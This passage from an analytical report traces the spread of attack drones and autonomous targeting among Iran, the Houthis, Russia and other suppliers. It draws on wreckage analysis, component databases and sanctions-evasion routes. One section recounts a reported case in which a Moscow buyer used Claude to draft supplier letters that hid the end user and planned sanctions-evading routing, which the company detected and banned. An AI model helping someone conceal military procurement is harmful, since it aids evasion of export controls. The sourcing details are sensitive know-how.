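Iran was not the Houthis' only source of weapons. Abdelrahman (2026), in *How Seized Stockpiles, Iran and Chinese Parts Built the Houthis’ Missile*, describes how they moved from small arms to ballistic missiles and drones over more than a decade, partly by seizing large quantities of weapons from the Yemeni military. But they could not have developed and produced most of the missiles and drones they paraded through Sana'a in September 2023 without outside help.

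Some of that help arrives as finished weapons. In late 2019 and early 2020, the US Navy stopped boats carrying an Iranian anti-aircraft missile known as the 358. Analysts believe it circles over an area until its own sensors detect an aircraft, then attacks. If they are right, Iran was shipping autonomous targeting to an armed group several years before the war in Ukraine drew wide attention to it. Aircraft are easy for such a weapon to pick out because there is little else in the sky to confuse its sensors.

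Other shipments contain parts. In July 2025, Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis seized a cargo weighing more than 750 tons, according to the US military. It included hundreds of missiles, hundreds of drone engines, and seekers, the sensors that steer a missile during its final approach. Iran denied any connection. The seekers matter more here than the engines because the supplier is passing on terminal guidance as a component that a local workshop can install.

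UN experts found that the Houthis assemble most types of their drones in the territory they control, using engines and electronics bought through intermediaries in Europe, the Middle East and Asia, according to TRENDS MENA. The experts also traced overland supplies to people and companies in Oman, but did not confirm that Iran was directly involved. Tehran says its support is only political.

The Ballistic Missile Non-Proliferation Youth Group's *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation* (2025) explains that Iran has taught armed groups to build missiles by combining simple, easily found components with complex ones from Iran. This is a sensible way to supply a client under embargo because the bulky parts never have to cross a border, and the client's continued need for the complex components gives the patron some influence. The training also passes on some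 of the tacit knowledge that Libya failed to buy from A. Q. Khan.

Most of what outsiders know about this trade comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen, which monitors the arms embargo. The panel has been cautious about Iran's role. Crisis Group quotes an earlier panel's finding that Iran broke the embargo by failing to prevent the transfer of missiles and drones. The panel could therefore hold Iran responsible without proving who had ordered the shipments.

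Seizures rose in 2025. The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis Attack Capabilities* explains that the UN panel mostly credits American and Israeli attacks for the rise, so a stricter embargo was probably not the cause. The attacks closed port facilities in Houthi territory, so smugglers had to send their cargoes through Aden, which the Houthis do not control, using false customs declarations. The attacks also depleted Houthi stocks and killed technical experts, though the panel thought enough capability remained.

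The Houthis have begun to supply others. Somali forces seized explosives and drones on their way from Yemen, according to the South24 Center, a research and news organisation in Aden, which summarised the panel's 2025 report. Its summary describes cooperation between the Houthis and al-Shabaab, a Somali jihadist group, at unprecedented levels, including military training. The panel also found signs that al-Shabaab was learning from the Houthis how to carry out drone attacks, according to the Sana'a Center's *UNSC Considers PoE Report Findings Ahead of Yemen Sanctions Vote*. *Houthis increase smuggling networks in African conflicts* (Shehadi, 2026) identifies Sudan's army as another suspected partner, but the evidence for this is weaker.

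If this trade grows, the Houthis will become a secondary supplier, as North Korea did with the Scud. The Houthis are Shia and al-Shabaab is Sunni, so their cooperation suggests that ideological differences may not stop armed groups from sharing weapons.

### How Russia turned the Shahed into the Geran

Iran's sale of drones to Russia is the best-documented case, because Ukraine has recovered so much wreckage. Iran first denied the sale, then admitted in November 2022 that it had sent a small number of drones before the invasion of Ukraine.

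Russia also bought the means to make Iranian drones itself. Leaked documents from the factory in the Russian region of Tatarstan describe a plan with three stages. Workers would reassemble drones shipped in pieces from Iran, then make the airframes, and finally produce whole drones with little Iranian help. Local production began in 2023 and had reached an estimated 2,700 drones a month by mid-2025, according to Long War Journal's *Russia reportedly sending Iran drones for use against the US and Israel* (2026). North Korea took about six years to go from sample Scuds to full production, but Russia started with a large aircraft industry and its supplier's cooperation, and a propeller drone is much easier to make than a ballistic missile.

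The Shahed's design has lasted because it is easy to change. IISS likens large one-way attack drones to traditional military aircraft, since engineers can upgrade both instead of replacing them. Russia has changed the Shahed's antennas, warhead and materials, and has fitted some Shaheds with anti-aircraft missiles to threaten the helicopters and jets that hunt them.

Many of Russia's changes to its drones have given humans more control. Chinese cameras and radio modems let an operator see through the drone's camera and steer it towards a moving target. The modems can connect several drones in a network that relays the signal, so the operator can be much further away. This gives Russia some of the benefits of autonomous targeting while a person still chooses the target, as long as Ukraine cannot jam the network.

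The evidence on autonomy is harder to interpret, though some of it points to Iran as the supplier. In June 2025 Ukrainian investigators found a jet-powered Shahed with an AI computer that could navigate despite jamming. A US Army assessment, *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), treats the drone as an example of Iranian technology. But Russia was already making and altering Shaheds by then, and the wreckage does not show who added the computer. Even if Iran did, the find would be evidence that it supplied autonomous navigation, not the ability to select targets.

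### Are Russian drones going back to Iran?

The best physical evidence comes from a drone that hit the British air base at Akrotiri, Cyprus, on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Britain's defence chief said an "Iranian-aligned group" had launched it from Lebanon (Ivanyshyn, *Iranian drone that struck British air base contained Russian technology, Times reports*). That description fits Hezbollah, but he did not name it.

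The wreckage reportedly contained a Russian Kometa-B satellite-navigation module. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian components found in drone that attacked UK airbase in Cyprus* (2026) notes that Ukraine had first found this module in drones it intercepted the previous December. If the newspaper report is correct, a Russian part reached an armed group in Lebanon within about three months of its first known appearance in Ukraine. Russia must also have supplied the part before the war on Iran began, since it could hardly have reached Lebanon and been installed in a drone in a day. This supports British defence secretary John Healey's claim that Russia began helping Iran before the attack.

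The evidence that Russia has delivered complete drones to Iran is weaker. In late March the Financial Times, citing Western intelligence, reported that Russia had been sending Iran drones, food and medicine since early that month. Officials told the paper that secret talks had begun shortly after the attack on Iran, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia sending drones to Iran, officials tell FT*. According to the original report, *Russia Sending Drones to Iran, Western Intelligence Says* (Judah, Foy and colleagues, 2026), the types of drone were not known, but the Geran-2 was likely. European officials told The New York Times only that Russia was preparing a delivery. Several governments appear to believe the story, but they may be relying on the same intelligence, and none has shown a captured drone.

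A drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March. US Army investigators have concluded that it was an Iranian jet-powered Shahed, according to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026). The attack does not show that Russia supplied the drone, though it is sometimes taken as a sign of this. Russia uses similar drones, but Iran has also developed its own, and the attack came too early for the reported March shipments to explain it.

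Iran appears to want Russia's improvements more than extra drones. "They need better drones," Antonio Giustozzi said of the Iranians in RUSI's *Russia sending drones to Iran, western intelligence says* (2026). In September, Western officials said that Tehran had asked for advanced Gerans, including jet-powered models, according to Ynet's *Iran seeks Russia's jet-powered upgrade of its Shahed drones* (2026). One of these, the Geran-5, flies at up to 600 km/h and has a new airframe closer to a cruise missile than to the original Shahed, according to Vivdych's *Iran armed Russia with Shaheds* (2026). Ukraine is struggling to intercept another jet model, the Geran-4, according to Harding's *Race to unlock secrets of Russia's deadly jet-drone* (2026). Iran's request does not show that Russia has delivered any of these models, and their main advantage is speed.

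Russia may have helped Iran more with information than with equipment. By July, American intelligence was investigating whether Russia had helped Iranian drones strike CIA facilities with unusual accuracy, according to International Business Times UK's *Iran's Drones Hit CIA Sites With 'Unusual Precision'* (2026). Judah and colleagues had already reported that Russia was giving Iran satellite imagery. Precision alone does not show that Iran has received autonomous targeting, because an ordinary Shahed can hit a building precisely if it has accurate coordinates.

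North Korea may be the next recipient. Ukraine's military intelligence chief said in 2025 that Russia had agreed to help North Korea set up production of Shahed-type drones. North Korea has sent Russia thousands of soldiers, so Moscow has a reason to help in return, but Ukraine has published no proof of a production line. According to the US Army assessment, North Korea was mainly learning by watching the war, and Kim Jong Un's announcements of AI-enabled drones were probably mostly propaganda.

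The table grades the main links in the Shahed's history and in related transfers.

| Link | Main evidence | Grade | Did autonomy pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran to the Houthis | Seized weapons and parts | Documented | Yes in some missiles; no sign of it in the drones |
| Iran to Hezbollah | Wreckage | Documented | Terminal guidance in a missile, according to Israel |
| Iran to Iraqi militias | Navigation unit from the attack in Jordan | Documented, if the FBI's tracing is right | No sign of it |
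| Iran to Russia | Wreckage and Iran's admission | Documented | Perhaps navigation without satellites |
| Russia to Iran and its allies: parts | Module reportedly found in Cyprus | Reported from wreckage; route inferred | No |
| Russia to Iran: whole drones | Western intelligence | Asserted | Unknown |
| Russia to North Korea: production | Ukrainian intelligence | Asserted | Unknown |

### What has the war done to Iran's ability to supply?

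After war began in February 2026, Iran urgently needed its own drones, and its supply routes became more dangerous. The war also turned Iran from a seller into a buyer, at least of the newest models. Israel struck the Iranian port of Bandar Anzali on the Caspian Sea, reportedly to interrupt Russian support. Iran had previously sent Shaheds to Russia across the same sea.

Even so, the war has not disarmed Iran's clients. In September the Houthis took control of the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea, according to Cyprus Mail's *How Yemen’s Houthis went from a small mountain militia* (2026). Two months later Gornall (2026), in *How much firepower do Yemen’s Houthis still possess?*, judged that they still had a large stockpile of long-range drones and missiles, although coalition strikes had destroyed launchers, factories and stores. Stockpiles and local workshops let a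 client keep fighting for some time after its patron gets into trouble.

Iran also seems to have kept sending the Houthis some supplies. *Shadow Man, IRGC flight and a secret meeting* (AlTaher, Harisi and colleagues, 2026) traces Iran's part in the Houthi offensive and points to an Iranian airliner that landed at the Houthi-held port of Hodeidah on 3 July. At the Security Council, Britain condemned reported flights of this kind as a breach of Yemen's sovereignty, but its representative said only that reports of technical experts and equipment on board would be worrying "if verified", according to the United Nations. Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons found in war zones, found in new research that Iranian support was still sustaining Houthi drone and missile production, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Houthis expand Red Sea threat with Iranian weapons, foreign tech*.

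These reports do not show how much Iran is sending compared with before the war. Deliveries may well have fallen while the Houthis used weapons they had stored or assembled earlier. It is clearer that Iran's troubles do not threaten Russia's production, because by 2025 Russia made most of the Geran-2 at home. By then, bombing the original designer could no longer stop the design from spreading.

### Chinese, Emirati and Turkish drones

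China became a leading exporter of armed drones in the 2010s, partly because the United States refused to sell its own to several Middle Eastern governments. China's buyers included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Egypt and Iraq. The main models, the Wing Loong and the CH-4, are reusable aircraft that a crew flies remotely. They gave buyers a long-range strike weapon but not autonomous targeting.

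In October 2024 the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies over the Garpiya, a Russian drone closely related to the Shahed. One of them made its engine. According to the US Army assessment, Ukrainian intelligence claims that Chinese companies supply AI software as well as hardware for Russian drones. Beijing denies giving direct military support. The engines and antennas are documented in wreckage, but the claim about software relies mainly on Ukrainian statements. CSIS attributes Russia's progress in autonomy largely to Russian developers, who adapt foreign components and published AI models. This suggests that they do not need a Chinese patron for the software. Ukraine also uses Chinese parts, though IISS notes that China has restricted direct exports of some of them.

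The UAE shows how a buyer of finished drones can become a patron. UN investigators identified Chinese-made Wing Loong drones in Libya, where the UAE backed the commander Khalifa Haftar. A BBC investigation linked one to a strike that killed 26 cadets in Tripoli in January 2020 and found that the UAE had operated it. The UAE denied this. If the BBC is right, the UAE gave Haftar air support while keeping the aircraft and crew, so it could end that support when it chose.

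The UAE's role in Sudan's civil war is more disputed. UN experts said there were credible allegations that it was arming the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting the army. Amnesty International later identified Chinese guided bombs that it said the UAE had almost certainly passed on. The UAE denies arming the group. The army has also had foreign drones, including Iranian and Turkish models. The evidence shows several patrons supplying precise weapons at the same time to forces accused of atrocities, but it does not show a transfer of autonomous targeting.

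Turkey has sold its Bayraktar TB2, a relatively cheap drone, to more than 30 countries. A human crew pilots it remotely and selects its targets. The drone helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenian forces in 2020 and helped Ukraine slow the Russian advance in early 2022. Most buyers got it through an ordinary commercial purchase that included training and maintenance.

### Did the Kargu-2 attack on its own in Libya?

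Turkey supplied the other side in Libya, the internationally recognised government in Tripoli. In March 2021 a UN panel reported that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating forces the year before. The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition with four rotors, made by the Turkish company STM. The panel said such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

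The panel did not say that a robot had decided by itself to kill someone, though news stories soon described this as the first such case. The panel's sentence covered ordinary drones as well as autonomous ones and reported no deaths from a Kargu-2, and "remotely engaged" could easily describe an attack by a human operator. STM's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. But STM had advertised the drone's autonomous functions, so the panel did not invent them.

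A photograph of wreckage shows that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, and the panel concluded that Turkey had broken the arms embargo by sending it. The claim that the drone attacked autonomously is an inference, apparently from its supposed capabilities. Nobody published the kind of evidence that Ukrainian investigators later recovered in Zaporizhzhia. Turkey may therefore have transferred autonomous targeting to a client that never used it, or that used it without leaving proof.

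### Israel's Harpy

Israel sold the Harpy, an autonomous weapon that dates from around 1990, to China in the 1990s, and also to India, South Korea and Turkey. The Harpy is a loitering munition that searches for enemy radar signals and dives on a radar it detects without further human instruction.

The Harpy was sold as an autonomous weapon. It needs no recognition model because it can locate and identify a radar from the signals the radar emits. China, one of the buyers, later displayed a very similar weapon, which suggests that it copied the design, though the resemblance alone cannot prove this.

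The sale also led to one of the clearest cases of pressure on a drone supplier. In 2004 the United States objected when Israel prepared to service or upgrade China's Harpys. It restricted defence cooperation until Israel agreed in 2005 to consult it on sensitive exports. Israel then tightened its own controls, but China had already owned the weapon for years. Israel's later Harop, which Azerbaijan used against Armenian forces, has a camera, and an operator normally stays in control.

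### Software for Ukraine, and Ukraine as a supplier

The most explicit transfer of autonomous targeting today is from Western companies to Ukraine. In July 2025 the American company Auterion announced it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Each kit is a small computer with software that adds terminal guidance to a drone Ukraine already has. The German company Helsing has contracts for thousands of attack drones with similar software, and says a human decides whether to strike.

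A patron's technology is not always better than its client's. IISS found that several Western drones had trouble with Russian jamming in Ukraine, which had to set up a testing programme to weed out foreign systems that did not suit the war. Western firms benefited too, because they could test their products in combat and improve them with Ukrainian feedback. Russia and Iran also both benefit from their relationship.

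Ukraine is now becoming a supplier. It kept nearly all its weapons at home for most of the war, but in 2025 its government began to allow controlled exports and joint production abroad. In early 2026 it said it would also let allies train AI models on its battlefield data. This access could matter more than drone exports because good labelled data is scarce. Ukraine can offer it without handing over the footage, but it has much less control over a model once an ally has trained it.

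Ukraine has also reportedly helped armed groups. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Ukrainian intelligence had sent about 20 drone operators and 150 small drones to the rebels who overthrew Syria's government, an ally of Russia. Ukraine denied Mali's accusation that it had helped separatists who ambushed Russian mercenaries. The Post relied on unnamed sources, Mali's government is hostile to Ukraine, and the drones in the Syrian report were piloted. But in both cases Ukraine and the armed group had a common enemy, which would be a familiar motive for helping.

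### Do patrons still have reasons to hold back?

The conditions that Kroenig linked to nuclear help apply only partly to drones. A shared enemy still explains a good deal of the help between Iran and the Houthis, Russia and Iran, and the United States and Ukraine. It explains less about Turkish and Chinese exports, which are often commercial.

A state's relative strength explains much less about whether it supplies drones than it did about whether it helped others get nuclear weapons. A client with a few hundred attack drones can hurt a great power, but it cannot restrict that power's actions as a nuclear-armed state could. The United States, China and Russia, or companies based there, have all supplied drones or the technology for them.

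Deniability has helped some patrons, though less than they may have hoped. UN experts spent years describing Houthi weapons as similar to Iran's without establishing who had sent them, while Iran denied sending them. But each drone that crashes or fails to explode leaves evidence. Iran's denials that it had supplied drones to Russia lasted only a few months once Ukraine had enough wreckage. Local assembly and openly sold parts make a supplier harder to identify, and the supplier of a software file could be even harder to identify if the client's own engineers install it.

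Being able to deny supplying weapons also doesn't protect a patron from the consequences of its client's actions. After the 2024 attack in Jordan, the United States bombed militias and Iranian forces in Iraq and Syria, and a leading Iraqi militia suspended its attacks, reportedly after pressure from Tehran. That pressure came only once the militia already had the weapons. The older approach was to withhold the weapon, as Moscow reportedly did when it refused to sell Scuds to North Korea.

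A client that can make and improve a drone itself no longer has to do what its patron wants. Russia outgrew its dependence on Iran within about three years. But a skilled client can also give its patron a better weapon in return, as Iran now hopes Russia will. A patron at war may value that more than it fears losing control over the client, especially when they share enemies.

Autonomy gives patrons a newer reason for caution, because the enemy may capture the recognition software that a drone carries into its territory. The unencrypted computer at Zaporizhzhia shows what a careless operator can expose. A patron that has spent heavily on a good model may prefer to give a poorly disciplined client an older one, or only a simple tracker. That would slow the spread of the best software, but an armed group may not need it to attack trucks or ships.

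So far, patrons seem to choose what to supply based on the client's needs more than on any special restraint about autonomy. Iran gave the Houthis missiles with seekers because ships and aircraft move. Its Shahed drones mostly attack fixed sites, for which coordinates are enough. Western governments and companies gave Ukraine terminal guidance because Russia was jamming the signals between Ukrainian pilots and their drones. If the Houthis' opponents began to jam Houthi drones as heavily as Russia and Ukraine jam each other's, Iran would have a much stronger reason to send the Houthis targeting software.

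## How much can be bought on the open market, and how do sanctioned buyers get the rest?

Almost every part of a modern attack drone is on sale to the public, including the small computers that help some Russian drones find their own targets. Sanctions bar Western companies from selling these parts to Russia or Iran, but companies in other countries can still buy and resell them. The best evidence of this trade comes from drone wreckage, because a chip usually carries its maker's name and sometimes a code for the week it left the factory.

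### What investigators find in wrecked drones

Ukraine's military intelligence agency lists the foreign parts it finds in Russian weapons in a public database, War & Sanctions. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) counted 5,534 parts from 190 weapons in March 2026. By 13 November the database had 6,377 entries from 214 weapons, according to *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026). The growth partly reflects how many wrecks Ukraine recovers and has time to examine, so it doesn't measure how fast Russia is importing parts.

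Shaheds contained Western electronics before Russia began making its own version. *Western Technology Found in Iran's 'Shahed' Drones*, by the Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO, lists microelectronics from the United States, Japan, Canada and Switzerland in the Iranian-made drones that Ukraine first shot down in autumn 2022. KSE Institute's *Two-thirds of foreign components in drones used in attacks on Ukraine* (2023) traced 69% of 174 foreign parts from three drone models to American companies.

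Newer drones also contain foreign parts. In 2025, Ukrainian intelligence took apart a Geran-3, a jet-powered Russian version of the Shahed, and identified 45 of them. About half came from American companies, eight from Chinese companies, seven from Swiss, three from German, two from British and one from a Japanese company.

On 12 August 2026, Ukraine shot down a Geran-4, a faster jet model, near Kyiv. According to a Ukrainian intelligence report described in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026), the drone contained nearly 100 foreign parts. Twelve had readable dates. Seven dated from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024, so Russia could not have taken them from a stockpile it built up before the export bans of 2022. The newest was an American company's timing chip made in March 2026, about five months before the drone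 was shot down.

Ukrainian agencies did most of these examinations, and Ukraine has an interest in embarrassing Western suppliers. But journalists from Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty also examined a Geran-4, according to UNITED24 Media's *Unboxing Russia’s Geran-4 Drone*. When Yurchenko and her partners sent photographs of the August parts to the manufacturers, none disputed that they were genuine. Vishay, an American company, said it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022, and the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics said it no longer operated there. Neither explained how its part had reached the drone. CTS, which made the timing chips, did not reply.

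Reports on the same drone can seem to contradict each other about where its parts come from, most likely because they count different things. Yurchenko writes that most of the foreign parts came from American companies, and Militarnyi's *Geran-4's On-Board Computer* (2026) puts the American share of the computer's components at more than three-quarters. But Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone* reports that most of the identified parts are Chinese. American chips make up most of a list of circuit-board components, while a list of larger parts includes the Chinese engine, modem and camera. Counting parts by company headquarters also doesn't show where they were made. The STMicroelectronics chip in the August drone counts as Swiss, but its markings indicate that the company assembled and tested it in Malaysia.

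### The computers in drones that find their own targets

In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence published its examination of the V2U, the Russian drone that had apparently been choosing its own targets. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency as saying that the drone's computer was a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin. Investigators later found the same family of small AI computers at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to UNITED24 Media, the V2U also had a light sensor from Japan's Sony and a relay from an Irish company.

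The V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile phone networks, so an operator could have been involved. Those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication, CSIS reports. That absence is stronger evidence of autonomy than the drone's Nvidia computer, which could also be used to stabilise video or help a drone navigate.

In June 2025, Ukraine shot down a Shahed variant labelled MS001 over the Sumy region. The official entry, War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), identifies its computer as a Jetson Orin Nano developer kit. Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI* reports that the drone also carried a radio modem and equipment for sending video. A person may therefore still have helped choose what it hit, although some commentators concluded that it found and attacked targets on its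 own.

Investigators have since found Nvidia modules in several other weapons. In August 2026 they found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. By November, nine of the database's more than 6,000 entries were for Nvidia parts, spread over seven kinds of drone and missile. One entry can stand for a part that Russia fits to thousands of drones, so the number of entries doesn't show how many Nvidia parts Russia uses.

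In January 2026, CSIS used the database to trace the origins of 705 drone parts that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. American companies had made about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory units and 38% of the sensors. China's share of the total was below 9%. CSIS included every processor that could theoretically run AI software, so many of the 465 are probably general-purpose chips used for other tasks. The figures show whose electronics Russia relies on, but not how many of its drones are autonomous.

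### Which parts are hard to get?

The table sorts a drone's main inputs by how easily an ordinary company could buy them. The groupings are judgements, and some goods fall between two groups.

| Input | Availability | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe, electric motors, batteries | Sold freely everywhere | Many |
| Common chips, hobby computers, SIM cards | Sold freely everywhere | Many |
| Daylight cameras | Sold freely everywhere | Many; Russia already uses Chinese ones |
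| Small AI processors | Sold freely, few makers | Weaker chips are enough for simple tracking |
| Thermal cameras | Sold freely, few makers; governments control the best | Chinese models |
| Small jet engines | Few makers; some controlled | Russia already uses Chinese ones |
| Jam-resistant satellite antennas | Controlled by many governments | Russian and Chinese models |
| Data-centre chips for training AI models | Most powerful ones controlled | Smaller chips, more slowly; models that others have already trained |

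Which group a part belongs to also depends on the buyer. The United States and the European Union restrict exports of microchips to Russia, but a robotics company in most other countries can order the same chip without a licence. American rules restrict the accelerators used in data centres but not the small modules that run a finished model inside a machine (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*). The rules aim to stop rivals from training powerful AI systems, which takes far more computing power than running a model that recognises a lorry.

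The freely sold parts are cheap. Each Geran has 8 to 12 transistors from the German company Infineon, which DroneXL found on eBay for $29.90. The kind of Jetson Orin used in the MS001 sells for $249 to $499. The Institute for Science and International Security found an earlier Nvidia Jetson in the Lancet loitering munition. A Lancet costs around $50,000, so a $500 processor would add only 1% to its price.

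The processor is a much larger share of a cheap drone's cost. The Molniya, a Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood, reportedly cost about $300 when it first appeared, and a Jetson would have nearly doubled that. CSIS reports that all the versions now in mass production come with a simple contrast tracker, which needs much less computing power. A reconnaissance version costs about $5,000, and far more of that goes to its good camera and satellite connection than to its airframe.

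Chinese parts can replace many of the Western ones. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals data on new Russian recon drone* describes a Russian reconnaissance and decoy drone made entirely of Chinese parts. But that drone has a simpler job than the V2U, and Russia still seems to prefer Western chips for some of the harder tasks. The MS001 uses a signal-processing chip from the American company Xilinx where earlier models used Chinese chips. UNITED24 Media suggests this change could reflect a search for reliability. If so, cutting off the American chip might leave the drone somewhat worse but still able to fly.

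Whether Chinese parts could replace Western ones is least certain for processors. Chinese companies are not among the top three suppliers of onboard computing in CSIS's data, even though Russia buys much of its other drone equipment from China. Either the Chinese processors are less suitable, or Russia has had little reason to switch while it can still get Nvidia's. Wreckage shows only which processors engineers chose, so we can't tell from it whether they would have accepted Chinese ones.

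### How do the parts reach sanctioned buyers?

Direct Western chip exports to Russia fell sharply after 2022, while shipments from mainland China and Hong Kong rose. CSIS calls China the main conduit. Journalists at the Kyiv Independent also found in shipment records that large quantities of American and European microchips were entering Russia, mainly from China. The seller of a part is therefore often in a different country from its maker, who may not know about the final sale.

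India became the second-largest supplier of restricted technology to Russia, according to 2024 press reports cited by CSIS. One exporter, a pharmaceutical company, shipped servers containing Nvidia chips as part of a trade worth about $300 million. Such servers can train AI models but do not go into drones. India has not joined the Western sanctions, so these exports were legal there. The United States has sanctioned some Indian firms for supplying Russia with dual-use technology. Those sanctions can cut a company off from American banks and suppliers, but Indian courts do not have to enforce them.

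Another case began with the 2024 drone attack in Jordan. After the FBI traced the drone's navigation unit to a company in Tehran, American prosecutors charged the company's founder and an employee of an American semiconductor firm with conspiring to send restricted electronics to Iran. Italy arrested the founder at Washington's request in December 2024, but released him the following month without extraditing him, days after Iran freed an Italian journalist.

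Wreckage can also expose much smaller purchases. Ukrainian intelligence recovered eight prepaid SIM cards from drones that Russia launched in 2025, all from one Lithuanian phone company. Yurchenko reports that someone had bought and activated them in 2024. Phone shops have no reason to ask customers about drones. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said in NV's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026) that Ukraine now records the serial number of every part it recovers. A manufacturer with good records can use a serial number to identify the first buyer, but each resale often makes the part harder to trace.

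Sanctions lists are also incomplete. Euromaidan Press' *More than half of these Russian drone makers aren’t sanctioned* covers 21 Russian companies that Ukrainian intelligence linked to drone production. Their products include a small attack drone with Russian-made machine vision. An exporter who checked customers against the official lists would not have found most of these companies there.

### A buyer in Moscow

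In a 2026 case, the American AI company Anthropic found that someone in Russia had been using its model Claude to buy goods, likely for the Russian government and defence industry. The user claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists the goods the buyer sought, including German instruments for measuring magnetic fields, several thousand solar wafers for use in space, oxygen systems for aircrew, and computer and encryption equipment. The buyer also had a contract to build a hospital for a unit of Russia's National Guard. Some of the orders cited contracts with government or defence customers, but Anthropic could not confirm who the other customers were. The case shows how a defence buyer works, but it doesn't show how Russia gets Jetson modules, because the list contains no drone processors.

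The buyer used Claude mostly for office work, which included finding intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, writing to suppliers in three languages, comparing prices and drafting tender documents. The messages to suppliers hid who would use the goods. Anthropic thinks Claude automated work that a procurement clerk would otherwise have done. Anthropic does not say how many of the goods arrived, so outsiders can't tell how much Claude helped.

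The buyer's briefings for the director, which Claude drafted, acknowledged that European controls blocked a direct sale and described sending goods through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". A supplier would have seen only a polite request for a quotation, but Anthropic could see both the request and the briefings, which together made the purpose clear.

Anthropic banned the account and began watching for attempts to open new ones. It admits that such activity is hard to detect because each request looks ordinary on its own. Detection also depends on the buyer using a service that a company monitors. A buyer who ran a published AI model on their own computer could get help with the same letters and spreadsheets without leaving a record for anyone to examine.

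### How small is a drone programme's order?

Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, a rate of 26,400 a year. If every one carried an Nvidia Jetson processor, at $249 to $499 each, the processors would cost $6.6 million to $13.2 million a year. This overstates Russia's needs, because most of the drones can use a simpler tracker. DroneXL cites estimates that more than $17 million worth of Nvidia components reached Russia through unofficial channels in 2023. If all of those components had been Jetsons, they would have been enough for a year of Molniya-2 launches at the September rate, though they probably included other products.

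Nvidia does not publish how many Jetsons it sells, so outsiders cannot calculate Russia's share precisely. Better figures exist for the Raspberry Pi, a cheap British computer popular with hobbyists and small manufacturers. Investigators found one in the tracking unit of the Geran-5, another of Russia's jet-powered drones. The computer's maker reported selling about 7 million computers and modules in 2024. Ukraine's commander-in-chief has said that Russia builds 404 Shahed-type drones a day, or about 147,000 a year. TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month* suggests a similar rate. If every one carried a Raspberry Pi, Russia would need about 2% of the world's annual supply, or about 5% at its planned rate of 1,000 drones a day.

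Suppose that 2% of all orders for a part are really for a drone factory, and that a very good officer recognises nine out of ten of these and wrongly suspects only one in twenty honest customers. Out of 10,000 orders, the officer would correctly flag 180 and wrongly flag 490. Nearly three-quarters of the suspects would be innocent, and investigating each one would cost far more than the part. In practice, the officer would not see most of these orders, because selling a hobby computer to a company in a country that isn't under sanctions does not usually require a licence.

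By contrast, an expert who saw the whole of Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges would have had little doubt about its purpose, because very few organisations had any reason to build such machines. The containers seized at Taranto held only about 2.5% of the parts, yet they helped expose the programme. The same percentage of the Molniya's processors would be 660 modules. An inspector who found them in a warehouse could not tell from the modules alone whether they were for drones, delivery robots or a university.

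Officers can probably learn more from the customer than from the part. An order for a Jetson is not suspicious in itself, but it is when the buyer is a new trading company with no website, no engineers and a sudden interest in robotics. Checking the customer is less effective when the buyer is a real electronics distributor with thousands of honest customers, because one diverted order hardly changes its accounts.

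### Is a specialised black market still needed?

Drone makers probably don't need a specialist network like A. Q. Khan's nuclear network to get most of their parts. Khan's customers needed his network because they could not get centrifuge designs, specially made components and expert advice anywhere else. A drone maker can buy most of its parts from general traders, who don't need to know anything about weapons. If one trader stops selling, another can order the same item from the same catalogue.

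If each of the 404 Shahed-type drones had between 45 and 100 foreign parts, like the Geran-3 and Geran-4 that investigators examined, Russia would need roughly 18,000 to 40,000 foreign parts every day. A few smugglers could not supply that many. It takes regular wholesale trade, with warehouses, bank payments and customs declarations, and governments can observe some of this without an informant. They may still find it hard to shut down, since the same companies and ports also handle ordinary commerce. Khan's network depended on two people who knew most of the others. Nobody has identified an equivalent pair for Russia's chip imports, and there may not be one because the trade is so ordinary.

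Specialist suppliers remain useful for parts that are harder to get. Russia gets the Geran's jet engines from a particular Chinese manufacturer. Good thermal cameras and jam-resistant antennas come from fewer suppliers, who are more likely to understand what a large order is for. Ukrainian intelligence named one Russian and two Chinese companies as key suppliers of the V2U. Losing one of them could disrupt production more than losing a general trader, at least until the factory adapted its design to use a substitute.

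An armed group needs much less. It could buy a few dozen processors at retail prices without attracting attention, and might spend less in total than a school robotics programme. But it could not get good battlefield data or skilled engineers from the same sellers.

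## Can AI models and stolen software replace scarce engineers?

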